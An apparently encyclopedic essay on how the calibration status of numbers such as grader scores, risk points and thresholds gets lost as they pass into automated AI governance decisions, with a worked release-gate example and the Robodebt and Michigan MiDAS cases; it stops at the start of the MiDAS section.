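# Propagating calibration status through automated AI governance decisions

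## Provisional numbers, validated numbers and the decisions built on them

Calibration status is a record of whether, how, when and for what use somebody checked a number, or the instrument that produced it, against a reference or later outcomes. Propagating the status means keeping that record attached to the number as it passes from the people who measured it to the rule or person that acts on it. The subject has developed in AI governance because developers, governments and online services now use numbers to settle many questions about AI systems, such as whether a model may go on sale, how much oversight a public agency's software needs, and which customers lose access. Many of these numbers are provisional parameters, meaning that people rely on them before anyone has shown that they are fit for that use. A provisional number may be exactly right, and with a new technology there is often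 nothing better available, but problems arise when people or automated rules act on it as if it were settled.

### Three automated decisions

In an automated governance decision, a rule turns a number into an action with little or no fresh judgement about the case. The usual device is a gate, which compares a score with a threshold and acts on the result. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, write the general rule as

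take action D if and only if Conf(D | E) > τ(D)

Here E is the available evidence, Conf(D | E) is the confidence, between 0 and 1, that this evidence warrants decision D, and τ(D) is a threshold that the organisation must fix in advance, higher where mistakes are more serious. Gates used in practice tend to be cruder. They compare a test score with a limit and don't account for confidence.

xAI (2025), the developer of the Grok models, published two release gates in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*. A model could go out only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal biology and chemistry benchmark, and only if its dishonesty rate stayed below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public test that compares a model's replies to neutral questions with its replies under pressure to lie. xAI gave no reason for either figure. The biology and chemistry gate has more parts than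 the comparison shows. Someone picked the queries, and some grader, human or machine, has to decide whether a reply counts as an answer before there is any score to hold against the limit.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a mandatory questionnaire that assigns the federal government's automated decision systems to risk levels. Its 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points, and 41 mitigation questions are worth up to 77. Earning at least 80% of the mitigation points reduces a project's risk score by 15%. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, places the project in one of four levels, divided at 25%, 50% and 75%, and the level determines which safeguards the department must apply. A project with 88 risk points scores 52%, which is Level III. If it has 62 mitigation points, the deduction lowers its score to 44%, which is Level II,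 but with 61 it stays at Level III. One point can therefore change the level, and the number of points each answer earns depends on weights that somebody had to assign. The Secretariat cites best practices and consultation as the tool's basis, but does not describe comparing the levels with the harm that systems later caused.

A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, can also cause a customer to lose access to a model. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, automated safeguards monitor traffic to its most cyber-capable models, and OpenAI may temporarily revoke access when suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. If a customer has not given each of its end users a separate identifier, the whole organisation can lose access. Such a decision depends on the classifier's output, the point at which an output counts as suspicious, and the amount of suspicious activity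 that triggers a response. OpenAI tells customers that these systems are "still being calibrated" and may occasionally catch legitimate security work, but the customer's software receives only an error code, `cyber_policy`.

The worked example from here on is an invented release gate. A developer runs a model on 400 test prompts. An AI grader, a second language model instructed to judge the answers, flags 32 of the answers as harmful, or 8%. The release limit is 5%. The developer has tested the grader on only 200 answers whose correct labels it already knew, 100 harmful and 100 harmless. As written, the gate compares only the 8% with the 5% limit, so it blocks the release. Whether the model's true rate of harmful answers is 8%, or even above 5%, depends on the grader's mistakes. That calculation belongs with the treatment of numerical uncertainty.

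### Calibration, validation, uncertainty and accuracy

Calibrating an instrument means comparing its readings with a reference. JCGM (2012), the joint committee that maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, divides calibration into two steps. The first establishes how the instrument's indications relate to known values, and the second uses that relation to turn a new indication into a result. For example, someone puts a thermometer in melting ice, reads 1 °C, and from then on subtracts a degree from readings near freezing. JCGM warns against confusing calibration with adjustment. The distinction matters here because an unadjusted instrument keeps giving the same wrong reading and the correction exists only in the record, so if the record is lost, the calibration is lost too.

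An AI grader can be calibrated in the same way. People label a set of answers, the grader judges the same set, and the comparison yields its sensitivity (the share of harmful answers that it flags) and its specificity (the share of harmless ones that it lets pass). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses both rates to correct the raw score, and gives the corrected figure an interval that reflects the limited size of the test set and the labelled set. It observes that such evaluations typically report a single figure with no interval. JCGM remarks that people often mistake the first step of calibration for the whole. A developer makes this mistake by measuring the grader's error rates but still passing the raw 8% to the gate.

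Forecasters use "calibration" differently, to mean agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Srivastava and Sah describe two organisations that each report 95% confidence that their AI system is operating safely. Such judgements prove right about 95% of the time at one organisation and 65% at the other, and only their track records distinguish the two reports. This test does not apply to a grader that answers yes or no, because the grader states no probability. It does apply to a classifier that outputs a score of 0.9. Until somebody has compared such scores with outcomes, a reader can conclude only that the case ranks above one scored 0.8. A classifier can also be calibrated in this sense without being useful. If 2 users in 100 are abusive, a program that assigns every user a 2% chance of abuse is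 perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish abusive users from the rest.

Validation is evidence that a number or method is fit for a stated purpose under stated conditions. JCGM defines verification as the provision of objective evidence that an item meets specified requirements, and validation as verification where those requirements are "adequate for an intended use". For example, a laboratory may take a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water and also validate it for human serum. Success with water does not show that the procedure is fit for use with serum.

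*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to AI tests, arguing that validity depends on the claim someone draws from a score as well as on the test. One example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions on which PhD experts score only 65%. A high score supports the claim that a model can answer specialised multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but gives little support to a claim of general graduate-level reasoning, which would need evidence from other kinds of task. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) adds that benchmark scores are a poor guide to performance in deployment even within a subject, because a fixed set of questions leaves out the behaviour of real users and adversaries, and the questions may have been in a model's training data.

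Exact figures can be misread in the same way. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 successful appeals for January to June 2026. Successful appeals were therefore 0.4% of bans and 10.6% of appeals. Either ratio could be mistaken for an error rate, but neither measures how often a ban was wrong, because most banned users never appealed and those who did are hardly a random sample. Anthropic does not present either ratio as an error rate.

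Statistical uncertainty is a separate concept. JCGM defines measurement uncertainty as the spread of the values that one may attribute to a quantity "based on the information used", so an interval covers only the sources of error included in the calculation. JCGM defines accuracy as closeness to the true value and gives it no number, because nobody can know the true value exactly. Machine-learning researchers use "accuracy" to mean the share of labelled cases that a model gets right, which can be calculated but is only as reliable as the labels.

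An unvalidated figure can therefore have a narrow interval. Suppose a developer grades 10,000 answers with an untested AI grader and reports a harmful rate of 8.0%, with a 95% interval from 7.5% to 8.5%. If the grader flags every answer that names a toxic chemical, including polite refusals, each rerun will repeat the error. This is false precision, because the figure looks better founded than its evidence allows. Suppose instead that qualified reviewers read 50 answers drawn at random from the model's real traffic, following a procedure already tested for that purpose, and find 4 harmful. The estimate is again 8%, but the interval runs from roughly 2% to 19%. This estimate is imprecise, but it measures harmful answers rather than mentions of toxic chemicals. Reviewing more answers would narrow its interval, whereas grading another 10,000 with the untested grader would leave the first estimate's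 error in place.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) gives a real example of the two problems together. After correction for grader error, the interval for the difference between two test conditions ran from about −15 to +20 percentage points, too wide to support a headline finding. More labelled data would have narrowed the interval, but the result would still have rested on the assumption that error rates measured on a 288-row audit also held for the 300 items under study. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a mismatch between the labelled answers and the answers under test can introduce bias that the paper's own diagnostics would not detect. So the developer in the invented example needs to know where its 200 labelled answers came from at least as much as it needs more of them.

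### Estimated and chosen parameters

The grader's sensitivity is an estimated parameter. The grader catches some definite share of harmful answers of a given kind, and evidence can bring the estimate closer to that share. The 5% limit is a chosen parameter, which someone sets by judgement or policy. It has no true value for an experiment to reveal, so nobody can calibrate it like a thermometer.

Measurement science accepts numbers of this sort. JCGM recognises "conventional" values, which people assign by agreement for a given purpose. For example, the standard acceleration of free fall is 9.80665 m/s², although the actual acceleration varies from place to place. JCGM also defines a target uncertainty, an upper limit on measurement uncertainty that someone sets according to how the results will be used.

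Data can only partly determine a threshold. Suppose a platform judges that leaving an abuser active does nine times as much harm as banning an innocent user, and let p be the probability that a given user is an abuser. Banning then has the lower expected harm when 9p > 1 − p, that is, when p exceeds 10%. This threshold depends on the nine-to-one ratio, which the platform chose. Using a classifier's score as p also assumes that the score is probabilistically calibrated. If only 2% of the users scored at 10% are abusers, then at the threshold the platform bans 49 innocent users for each abuser, instead of the nine implied by its chosen ratio.

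Many governance numbers combine empirical claims with policy decisions. The Canadian tool's weights are supposed to reflect the level of risk each answer introduces, which is a claim that experience could contradict. Its boundary between Level II and Level III is a decision about how much oversight to demand. Labeling the final tier simply "validated" or "provisional" would obscure this difference.

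A limit is a choice, but it is still open to criticism, and its reasons, author and review date can be recorded. Srivastava and Sah propose that boards or governance committees set thresholds, and that this job be kept separate from both producing and verifying the evidence. The history of xAI's limits shows why such a record is useful. The successor framework of June 2026 (xAI, 2026) still requires evaluation before public release, but it replaces the 1-in-20 and 1-in-2 limits with safety margins and an overall judgement that considers how robust and reliable the evaluation methods were. This may well be an improvement, since a dishonesty limit of 1 in 2 was hard to defend. But because xAI published no reasons for the old limits, outsiders cannot tell whether it found them too lax or just inconvenient.

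### What a calibration status has to say

Srivastava and Sah imagine two hospitals that deploy the same diagnostic model and both report 94% accuracy. One hospital brought the model in through a randomised rollout, logs each occasion on which a clinician overrules it, watches for drift and keeps an audit trail. The other let clinicians use it where they found it helpful, and has the 94% and nothing else. The figure is the same in both places and cannot express the difference, so a separate record must. For the invented release gate it might look like this:

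| The status states | For the grader's error rates (estimated) | For the 5% limit (chosen) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether anyone checked it | Yes, against 200 labelled answers | Not a measurement; give the reasons instead |
| Who did so | The developer itself | Who set the limit, and on what authority |
| For what use | Estimating a harm rate, or deciding a release | Which decision the limit governs |
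| Within what range | The kinds of prompt and answer among the 200 | Which models and products it covers |
| Until when | Until the grader, its instructions or the prompts change | The review date |

The name of the checker matters because a developer has an interest in passing its own gate. Ho and colleagues report that the US Office of Management and Budget requires federal agencies with "high-impact" AI to have an independent reviewer look for gaps in each system's impact assessment. The intended use needs its own entry because nobody can infer it from the others. JCGM notes that an unbroken traceability chain, the documented series of calibrations that links a result to a reference, does not ensure that the uncertainty is adequate for a given purpose or that nobody made a mistake. The range entry gives the validity range, the conditions or values within which someone has shown the measurement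 to work. In the example, a grader tested on short English answers would have no established error rates for long answers in Korean.

JCGM requires any claim of traceability to specify when the reference was used. Calibration goes out of date faster in AI, since developers retrain models and users change their habits. Srivastava and Sah sketch the loss of confidence as an exponential decay, but concede that real evidence often loses its value in jumps. If so, an expiry condition such as "until the grader's underlying model changes" will often protect a decision better than a calendar date. The Canadian rules use both scheduled reviews and reviews triggered by changes in a system's functionality or scope.

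The calibration status also needs an "unknown" value. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat instructs departments that cannot answer a question to select the option with the lowest score. On the 65 risk questions, a department's lack of knowledge about its own system therefore lowers its risk score, and the final percentage does not show that any answers were unknown.

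## How a qualification is lost on the way to a decision

The gate in the invented example receives one number, 8%. The people who tested the grader know they used only 200 labelled answers, but the gate has no input for that fact, so it is lost even though no one hid it. Qualifications are also lost when a colleague condenses a report, when an author cites a hypothesis as a finding, and when an analyst reports only a single figure because they believe the audience wants one. The fix depends on which of these happened.

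### Interface collapse between programs

An AI agent carries out a task in steps, calling search engines and other software and passing results from one component to the next. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that information about uncertainty is lost in these handoffs. The receiving component requires a finished item, such as a search query or a completed form field, so the sending component has to produce one even if it was uncertain.

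Let Y be the set of possible outputs, and let π be the probabilities that the sender assigns to them before it commits. The interface is then a map

Φ: Δ(Y) → Y

where Δ(Y) is the set of all probability distributions over Y. The map takes a whole distribution and returns one output, for example the most probable. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that must choose among three search queries. In one state it gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and in another 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. Both states send the first query, so the search engine cannot distinguish a firm choice from a near-tie. The paper calls this interface collapse.

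Entropy, which measures how widely a distribution spreads over its options, gives a rough size for the loss:

H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y)

A single committed output has zero entropy, so all of H(π) is lost at the handoff. The firm choice loses 0.33 bits and the near-tie loses 1.58, almost the maximum for three options. Shi and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, since entropy does not capture every kind of doubt.

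The receiver cannot tell the two cases apart from the query alone. The query is the same in both, so any rule that computes a doubt score only from the query must give both cases the same score. A checker that can also see the original question or the search results may do better, and the paper describes such checks as useful and often necessary. But the checker assesses the query afresh, with no record that the agent nearly chose a different one.

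"Confidence laundering" is the paper's term for what happens when the next step over-trusts an uncertain result because it arrives in a clean form. A complete tool call looks ready to run, and a filled-in field looks as if someone has checked it. In one example, a user asks where the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight* was born. The search results name two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard. The agent passes on a summary saying that Zimmer composed the soundtrack and was born in Germany, with no indication to the next component that the question was ambiguous.

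The grader at the release gate makes the same kind of handoff 400 times, once for each answer. Its confidence may have been near 100% for all 32 answers it flagged, or near 100% for 12 and near 50% for the other 20. The flagged rate is 8% either way. In the second case, a small change to the grader's instructions might reverse those 20 verdicts, which would lower the rate to 3% and allow the model to pass the gate.

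Sending the grader's uncertainty along with its verdicts would help, but it would not supply a calibration status. The distribution π describes how uncertain a component is, and a component can be wrong with high confidence. An untested grader might assign a 0.99 probability of harm to every polite refusal that it mistakes for a harmful answer. π does not show whether anyone has compared the grader's verdicts with correct labels, so someone has to attach that information separately. OpenAI's notice about its cyber safeguards is information of this kind, and it never reaches the customer's program.

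### How much doubt a receiver can recover

To compare different kinds of message, Shi and colleagues ran an experiment with Qwen-1.5B, a small language model, and HotpotQA, a set of questions that often require facts from several sources. For each question, the model wrote a search query, read the titles and snippets from a web search, and gave an answer. The researchers collected 20 answers per question and grouped them by meaning. The model was stable on a question if most answers fell into one group and uncertain if they scattered over many. They then applied a threshold to the entropy of the groups to label the uncertainty as low or high.

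A downstream predictor then predicted the label from one of four messages. The main measure was AUROC, the chance that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen high-uncertainty case above a randomly chosen low-uncertainty one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Message to the next component | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and a numerical uncertainty score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
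| Answer and a description of the uncertainty in words | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and a signal taken from the model's internal activations | 0.874 | 89.3% |

HotpotQA's difficulty labels could not replace these signals. Uncertainty was high for 78% of easy questions, 82% of medium questions and 77% of hard questions.

The accuracy column is less impressive than it looks because 79% of the 600 questions had high uncertainty. If the predictor's test questions had a similar mix, a program that always answered "high" would have been right about 79% of the time. That is more accurate than the predictor was with the first two messages and about as accurate as it was with the third. AUROC is better evidence because it does not reward a constant guess, and it rose with each richer message.

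The activations had an advantage because the label came from the same model's behaviour and the researchers trained probes on them to predict it. The experiment tested only detection, so it does not establish that the unstable answers were wrong, or that a component that knew about the instability would have made a better decision. The paper also reports that uncertainty signals reduced overconfidence in several other models, but does not explain how the researchers ran that comparison.

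Shi and colleagues chose a small model because a stronger one might give stable answers to most of the questions and leave little uncertainty to detect. We therefore cannot apply the figures to the much larger models that run agents at the end of 2026. The argument about the map does not depend on model size, since any interface that accepts one output will merge some different states.

The result for words may matter more for governance than the result for activations. Passing activations requires access to the model's internals and a receiver that can use them, and an auditor cannot read them. A written description needs neither, and in this experiment it recovered considerably more than a single score. One reason may be that a score gives the amount of doubt but not its source. The next component should ask the user if the agent was unsure what they meant, but search again if the search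 results were thin.

### When the signal arrives but its meaning changes

A measure of doubt can also survive the handoff and mislead its new reader. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, survey the research on systems built around language models and propose a notation for tracking what an uncertainty signal means at each point:

u = ⟨s, o, d, r, (a, c)⟩

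The signal s might be a score, a warning or a measure of disagreement. The object o is what the uncertainty is about. The decision role d is how somebody uses the signal, and the reuse locus r is where the signal becomes available for use, such as a program's stored state or an audit report. The last pair distinguishes a, the party whose uncertainty the signal expresses, from c, the party that acts on it.

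In one worked example, an employee asks a company policy assistant whether to approve an exception so that a contractor can buy a laptop. The passages the system finds cover employees but contain little about contractors. While drafting its answer, the model produces an internal confidence signal, which the surrounding software uses to decide whether to continue. If support for the answer stays weak, the employee sees a warning that the policy coverage looks incomplete. By then the signal's form, reader and purpose have changed, and it concerns whether the employee knows enough to decide rather than the quality of a draft. If such cases recur, an auditor may later see a record that contractor questions often need human review.

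None of these changes is a mistake, because at each one somebody restated the signal to suit its new use. In the release gate the same fields can change with no restatement at all:

| Field | One verdict from the grader | The rate at the gate | The entry in a release report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | "Harmful" | 8% | "Failed harm evaluation" |
| Object | One answer | The model's answers to 400 test prompts | The safety of the product |
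| Decision role | Diagnosis | Blocking or allowing a release | Evidence for a later approval |
| Reuse locus | The evaluation log | A field that the gate reads | A document that the developer keeps |
| Whose uncertainty | The grader's | The evaluation team's | The developer's |
| Who acts on it | The evaluation script | The gate | A review committee |

Xia and colleagues name three failures that can follow. Semantic drift occurs when a quantity changes meaning after someone transforms it or hands it on. Suppose the developer runs the grader five times on one answer and gets "harmful" four times. A script stores the agreement as `confidence: 0.8`, and the next reader takes this for an 80% chance that the answer is harmful. But the number measures the grader's consistency, so a grader that made the same mistake on every run would score 1.0.

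Object drift happens when a reader takes uncertainty about one thing as uncertainty about another. The 8% describes answers to 400 prompts, which the developer may have written to provoke harmful replies. A manager who reads it as the share of harmful answers that customers will see has changed the object. That share might be far lower for ordinary customers and far higher for determined attackers.

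Role mismatch means using a signal for a stronger purpose than it supports. Suppose the developer built the grader to compare successive versions of a model, and that it catches every harmful answer but also flags 4% of harmless ones. Two versions with true harm rates of 3% and 6% would score about 6.9% and 9.8%. The grader ranks them correctly, as it was built to do. If the developer then uses its scores to enforce a 5% limit, both versions are blocked, although the first has a true rate within the limit.

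The survey attributes the mismatch to the different requirements of each role. Diagnosis mainly needs a useful ordering. A signal that controls a running system needs a threshold that behaves consistently, while evidence for a release or an audit depends more on its scope, coverage and traceability. Xia and colleagues suggest that a signal that has lost its scope or provenance should not control anything, and note that current systems rarely enforce this.

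They also point to a trade-off that fits the experiment with Qwen-1.5B. Richer signals preserve more distinctions but are harder to pass between components, whereas a single score is easy to pass but carries little information about its own limits. If the technical system drops a signal at one of its internal interfaces, later governance steps cannot restore it. The survey documents these mechanisms but does not measure how often they occur. By its own account, evidence is scarcest on what organisations do with documented uncertainty, so older research on organisations must fill part of that gap.

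### How organisations and texts shed doubt

March and Simon's *Organizations* (1958, second edition 1993) gives the classic account of this loss, which it calls uncertainty absorption. Someone draws a conclusion from a body of evidence and passes on the conclusion instead of the evidence. For example, a purchasing manager reports that a supplier is reliable, and the production department plans around that without seeing the delivery records. Because the recipients can't check the conclusion against the evidence, they rely on their confidence in its source. March and Simon therefore expected the people who absorb uncertainty to gain influence. At the release gate, the evaluation team may have more say over the outcome than the executive who formally owns the decision.

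In *Laboratory Life*, Latour and Woolgar (1979) studied a biology laboratory and classified scientific statements by the qualifiers attached to them. A claim may begin as a speculation, then appear as something that a named group has reported, and later as a plain assertion with no author. Eventually nobody states it, because everyone takes it for granted or has built it into a piece of equipment. A critic can restore the qualifier by writing that a certain group merely "claimed" the result. On this account, the wording of a claim depends on how later authors use it as well as on new evidence. A software counterpart would be a limit that one analyst tentatively proposed in a memo and that now appears in a configuration file as `0.05`.

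In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) developed an idea from his 1990 study of nuclear missile guidance. He related people's uncertainty about a technology to their social distance from the work behind it. Those who produce the knowledge know its difficulties. People who are committed to the technology but did not do the work, such as programme managers, have the fewest doubts. Opponents and people committed to a rival technology have the most. A graph of uncertainty against distance therefore dips in the middle, which gives the trough its name. If the same pattern holds at the gate, the people who run or depend on the release process will trust the 8% most.

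Lahsen challenged this picture after observing climate modellers and interviewing them and their colleagues. Several groups contribute to a climate model, so producers and users are hard to separate. Modellers were also sometimes less able than some users to identify their own models' shortcomings. The objection also applies easily to AI, where one company may write a test, run it and rely on the result. If producers can be overconfident too, then asking the evaluation team for its doubts will not reveal every reason for doubt.

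The economist Charles Manski traces the problem to an earlier step, when analysts choose what to publish. He uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact predictions and strong conclusions that rest on weak data or unsupported assumptions. A leading example in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011) is the US Congressional Budget Office's "score" for proposed laws. In 2010 the office and a congressional tax committee estimated that health-care legislation would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years, and they gave no range for the headline figure. Manski calls this conventional certitude, because people accept the number by convention whether or not it is accurate. He also describes wishful extrapolation, in which an analyst assumes without good grounds that a result will hold in conditions nobody has studied. Using a grader's error rates outside its validity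 range is an example.

These accounts differ on where a reviewer would find the missing qualification. On March and Simon's account, the reviewer would expect to find it in the evidence the evaluation team kept, and on MacKenzie's, by talking to the people who did the work. On Latour and Woolgar's, the reviewer would trace the claim back through earlier documents until the qualification reappears. If Manski's account fits the case, the first published version will already lack a range, and the remedy is to make analysts report one. If the producers never recognised the weakness, as Lahsen found with some climate modellers, none of these searches will uncover it, and somebody else will have to test the instrument.

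A hedge may also be passed on word for word and still fail to inform. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* retells a case from Sherman Kent, an early authority on intelligence analysis. A 1951 US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Kent later asked the board members who had approved the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ran from about 20% to about 80%. Labels such as "medium risk" can hide the same kind of disagreement unless the document defines them.

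### Losses measured in citations and summaries

In *How Citation Distortions Create Unfounded Authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced one claim through the medical literature, that β amyloid, a protein best known from Alzheimer's disease, is produced in the muscles of patients with the muscle disease inclusion body myositis and injures them. He mapped 242 papers and the 675 citations among them that addressed the claim. Authors tended to cite papers that supported it and leave out those that weakened or refuted it. Papers with no new data repeated the claim, which made its support look larger than it was. Some hypotheses became accepted as fact through citation alone, because later papers cited them as findings. Greenberg found the same distortions in successful grant applications.

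This comes close to a direct observation of the process that Latour and Woolgar described, though dropped qualifiers were only part of the problem. A reader who restored every missing "may" would still have received a selective picture, because the contrary papers were absent. One claim in one specialism cannot establish how common the pattern is, but it does show that a long list of references can rest on very little evidence. This matters when a safety framework justifies a threshold by citing another framework that used the same figure.

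Language models now do much of the summarising that colleagues and reviewers used to do. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, looking for conclusions broader than the source supported. A summary might drop the reference to a particular group of patients, change "the treatment was effective in this trial" to "the treatment is effective", or turn a description into a recommendation. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. When compared with summaries written by people, the models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad generalisation.

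The same edits would seriously distort an evaluation report. "The grader flagged 8% of the answers to our 400 test prompts" could become "the model gives harmful answers 8% of the time". The second version keeps the number but omits the grader and the prompts, which are the two main reasons for caution. In the survey's terms, this is object drift caused by a change of grammar. However, some such changes are ordinary scientific style, and the study compared texts without testing whether readers drew worse conclusions from them.

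Newer models in the sample tended to do worse than older ones, which counts against the assumption that general progress will remove the problem. But all ten are well behind the models in use at the end of 2026, so neither the rates nor the trend can replace testing a current model. A developer that uses a new model to summarise its evaluations can run a comparable check by marking the qualifications in its original reports and counting how many appear in the summaries.

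### Why organisations drop detail, and what has to survive

The most important reply to the complaint about lost qualifications is that no organisation could act if each decision reopened all the earlier ones. Seidl, Lê and Jarzabkowski (2021), in *The generative potential of Luhmann’s theorizing*, explain that the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann used the term "uncertainty absorption" for what happens when people take one decision as the basis for the next. In their example, a hospital decides to open a radiology department. Those who then recruit radiologists and buy scanners do not have to ask again whether patients will need the service, so they can concentrate on qualifications and delivery dates. By absorbing uncertainty at each step, an organisation can break a task that nobody could manage whole into a series of manageable decisions.

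Luhmann argued that announcing a decision also reveals that there were alternatives, and that people who keep those alternatives in mind have a lasting reason not to accept the choice. He concluded that organisations have to conceal this paradox in order to act, because dwelling on it leads to paralysis. On that view, a gate that displayed every doubt about its inputs would invite an argument over every release.

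The hospital example supports the first part of this better than the second. The recruiters can treat the new department as settled while others keep a record that the plan depends on a forecast of demand. If the forecast turns out to be wrong, somebody can find out which purchases depended on it. Keeping this record doesn't require anyone to reconsider the plan regularly. An organisation can therefore treat a decision as closed and still record the conditions under which people should reopen it.

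Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, reaches a similar position from a close reading of AI companies' safety documents. A public document has to compress the internal record, and the compression is accountable if a reader can retrace the main steps from the task to the result, the threshold, and then the safeguards and remaining risk. His main case is the persuasion section of OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, an older model. The card rated voice as low risk and found that text crossed "marginally" into medium, but the section heading gives a single score of "Medium". Samadi suggests that the category may be passed on more easily than the qualification. He does not test this on readers, though it would be consistent with the results on citations and summaries.

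Shi and colleagues suggest passing on enough detail for the receiver to decide whether to continue, check, retry, ask for clarification, decline or send the case elsewhere. By that standard, the wording of the 400 prompts can stay in the evaluation team's files, as long as somebody can find it. The information passed to the gate needs to include what the 8% measures, whether anyone has validated the grader for release decisions, and whether plausible grader error could move the result across the limit. If such an error could change which side of the limit the result falls on, that is the most important fact to report with the 8%; otherwise, most of the remaining detail makes no difference to this release.

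A short message can give the result with its qualifications, such as "8% flagged on 400 test prompts; grader not validated for release decisions; result could fall below the 5% limit", and link to the full record. Each later program or author should copy these entries unchanged, even when writing a new summary around them. Greenberg's citation network and the models' summaries both show that a qualification can be lost when every writer is free to rephrase it.

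## Documented cases: scores used by public agencies, hospitals and security teams

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, a qualification in one government document was missing from another written less than three weeks later. In the other cases, an unemployment agency, hospitals and computer security teams acted on numbers whose limits someone knew or could have found out. The limits had no effect for different reasons in different cases, so a status flag, a machine-readable mark of a number's calibration status, would have helped in only some of them.

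### Robodebt's averaged income

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services claimed money back from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings while on welfare. It took the income employers had reported to the tax office, divided it evenly over the fortnights of the employment period, often a whole year, and compared the result with what each person had declared. If the average exceeded what a recipient could earn before losing benefit, the system raised a debt.

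The law, however, tied benefits to actual income in each fortnight. Suppose a student earns $13,000 over 13 fortnights of full-time work, then claims benefits for 13 fortnights and correctly declares no income. Averaging assigns $500 to each of the 26 fortnights, so the student appears to have hidden $500 in every fortnight on benefits. The annual total is correct, but it does not show when the student earned the money. An expert witness wrote in *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

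Officials knew about this limit. Glenn (2017), then Acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, explained in *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* that compliance officers used to ask recipients for payslips and then use legal powers to get payroll records from employers. Their guidelines allowed averaging only after every other means had failed. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for the policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. Separate policy advice was that a debt calculated this way might be wrong.

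The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme traced what happened to these warnings. Its overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), describes a February 2015 minute to ministers that still recorded DSS's view that the law would have to change. By 3 March, the draft Cabinet proposal said that no legislation was required. It did not mention averaging and falsely said that the method of assessing income would stay the same.

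The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) that one official had intentionally misled DSS staff who were preparing the proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission made these findings on the balance of probabilities, judged that there was too little admissible evidence for criminal charges, and cleared the other four people it investigated.

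Income averaging had been a last resort, but automation made it the usual method. DHS had investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year by hand, and it expected to carry out about 783,000 interventions in 2016–17. It stopped asking employers for records, so it averaged the income of anyone who did not reply. In a 2015 pilot, only about 40% of people had made contact after the first letter. By 27 January 2017, 76% of the people who had been through the online system, 99,404 in all, had debts based on averaging.

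Much of the public argument was about a different figure, the roughly 20% of people contacted by DHS who turned out to owe nothing. Critics called this the error rate. Glenn disagreed because these people had explained a discrepancy before any debt was raised, and the earlier manual process had produced a similar share. He was right about what the 20% measured, but because it covered only cases where no debt was raised, it could not show how many of the debts that went ahead were wrong. Glenn asked DHS whether it had modelled how many debts it was likely to overstate, and DHS said it had not.

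In the complaints he investigated, one debt fell from $5,874.53 to zero after the person supplied more information, another from $3,777.43 to zero and a third from $2,203.24 to $332.21. The original figures were falsely precise, since a debt stated to the cent could be wrong by its entire amount. People who complain are not a random sample, so these cases can't be used to estimate the overall error rate.

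Glenn recommended something close to a status flag. He wanted the letters and the online system to warn that debts based on averaged income might be less accurate, especially for people whose earnings fluctuated. But the warning would have gone only to the person accused of owing money, and the program would have kept raising debts as before. His report also found the debts accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS". Ministers and officials went on to cite the report as proof that the scheme was lawful and appropriate, even though the problem was the information DHS relied on. They also cited it against a Senate committee that had criticised the scheme. The Parliament of Australia's *Conclusions and recommendations* records a committee's call for debts to be based on actual fortnightly earnings instead of an assumed average.

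The faults became public in December 2016, when DHS was sending 20,000 notices a week and journalists began reporting debts that were plainly wrong. The administrative appeals tribunal set debts aside because averaging alone could not prove them. DHS corrected those cases but kept using the method, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish those decisions. In August 2018 a law firm sent DSS draft advice that averaging was not permissible, but nobody had it finalised or acted on it. The government conceded only in 2019, after two recipients went to the Federal Court and the Solicitor-General advised that averaged data could not establish a debt.

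It later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off another $1.751 billion. These totals cover every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, including those of people who did owe something, so they measure how widely DHS used an invalid method, not how much it overcharged. They also leave out the hardship and distress that the Royal Commission described.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

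Michigan's unemployment agency introduced its Integrated Data Automated System, MiDAS, in October 2013. The program looked for discrepancies between claimants' records and information from employers and other sources, then sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant didn't reply or the answers were unsatisfactory, it could issue a finding of fraud without any employee looking at the case. Claimants who sued also alleged that it spread a worker's quarterly wages evenly over the weeks of the quarter, the same mistake Robodebt made over a longer period.

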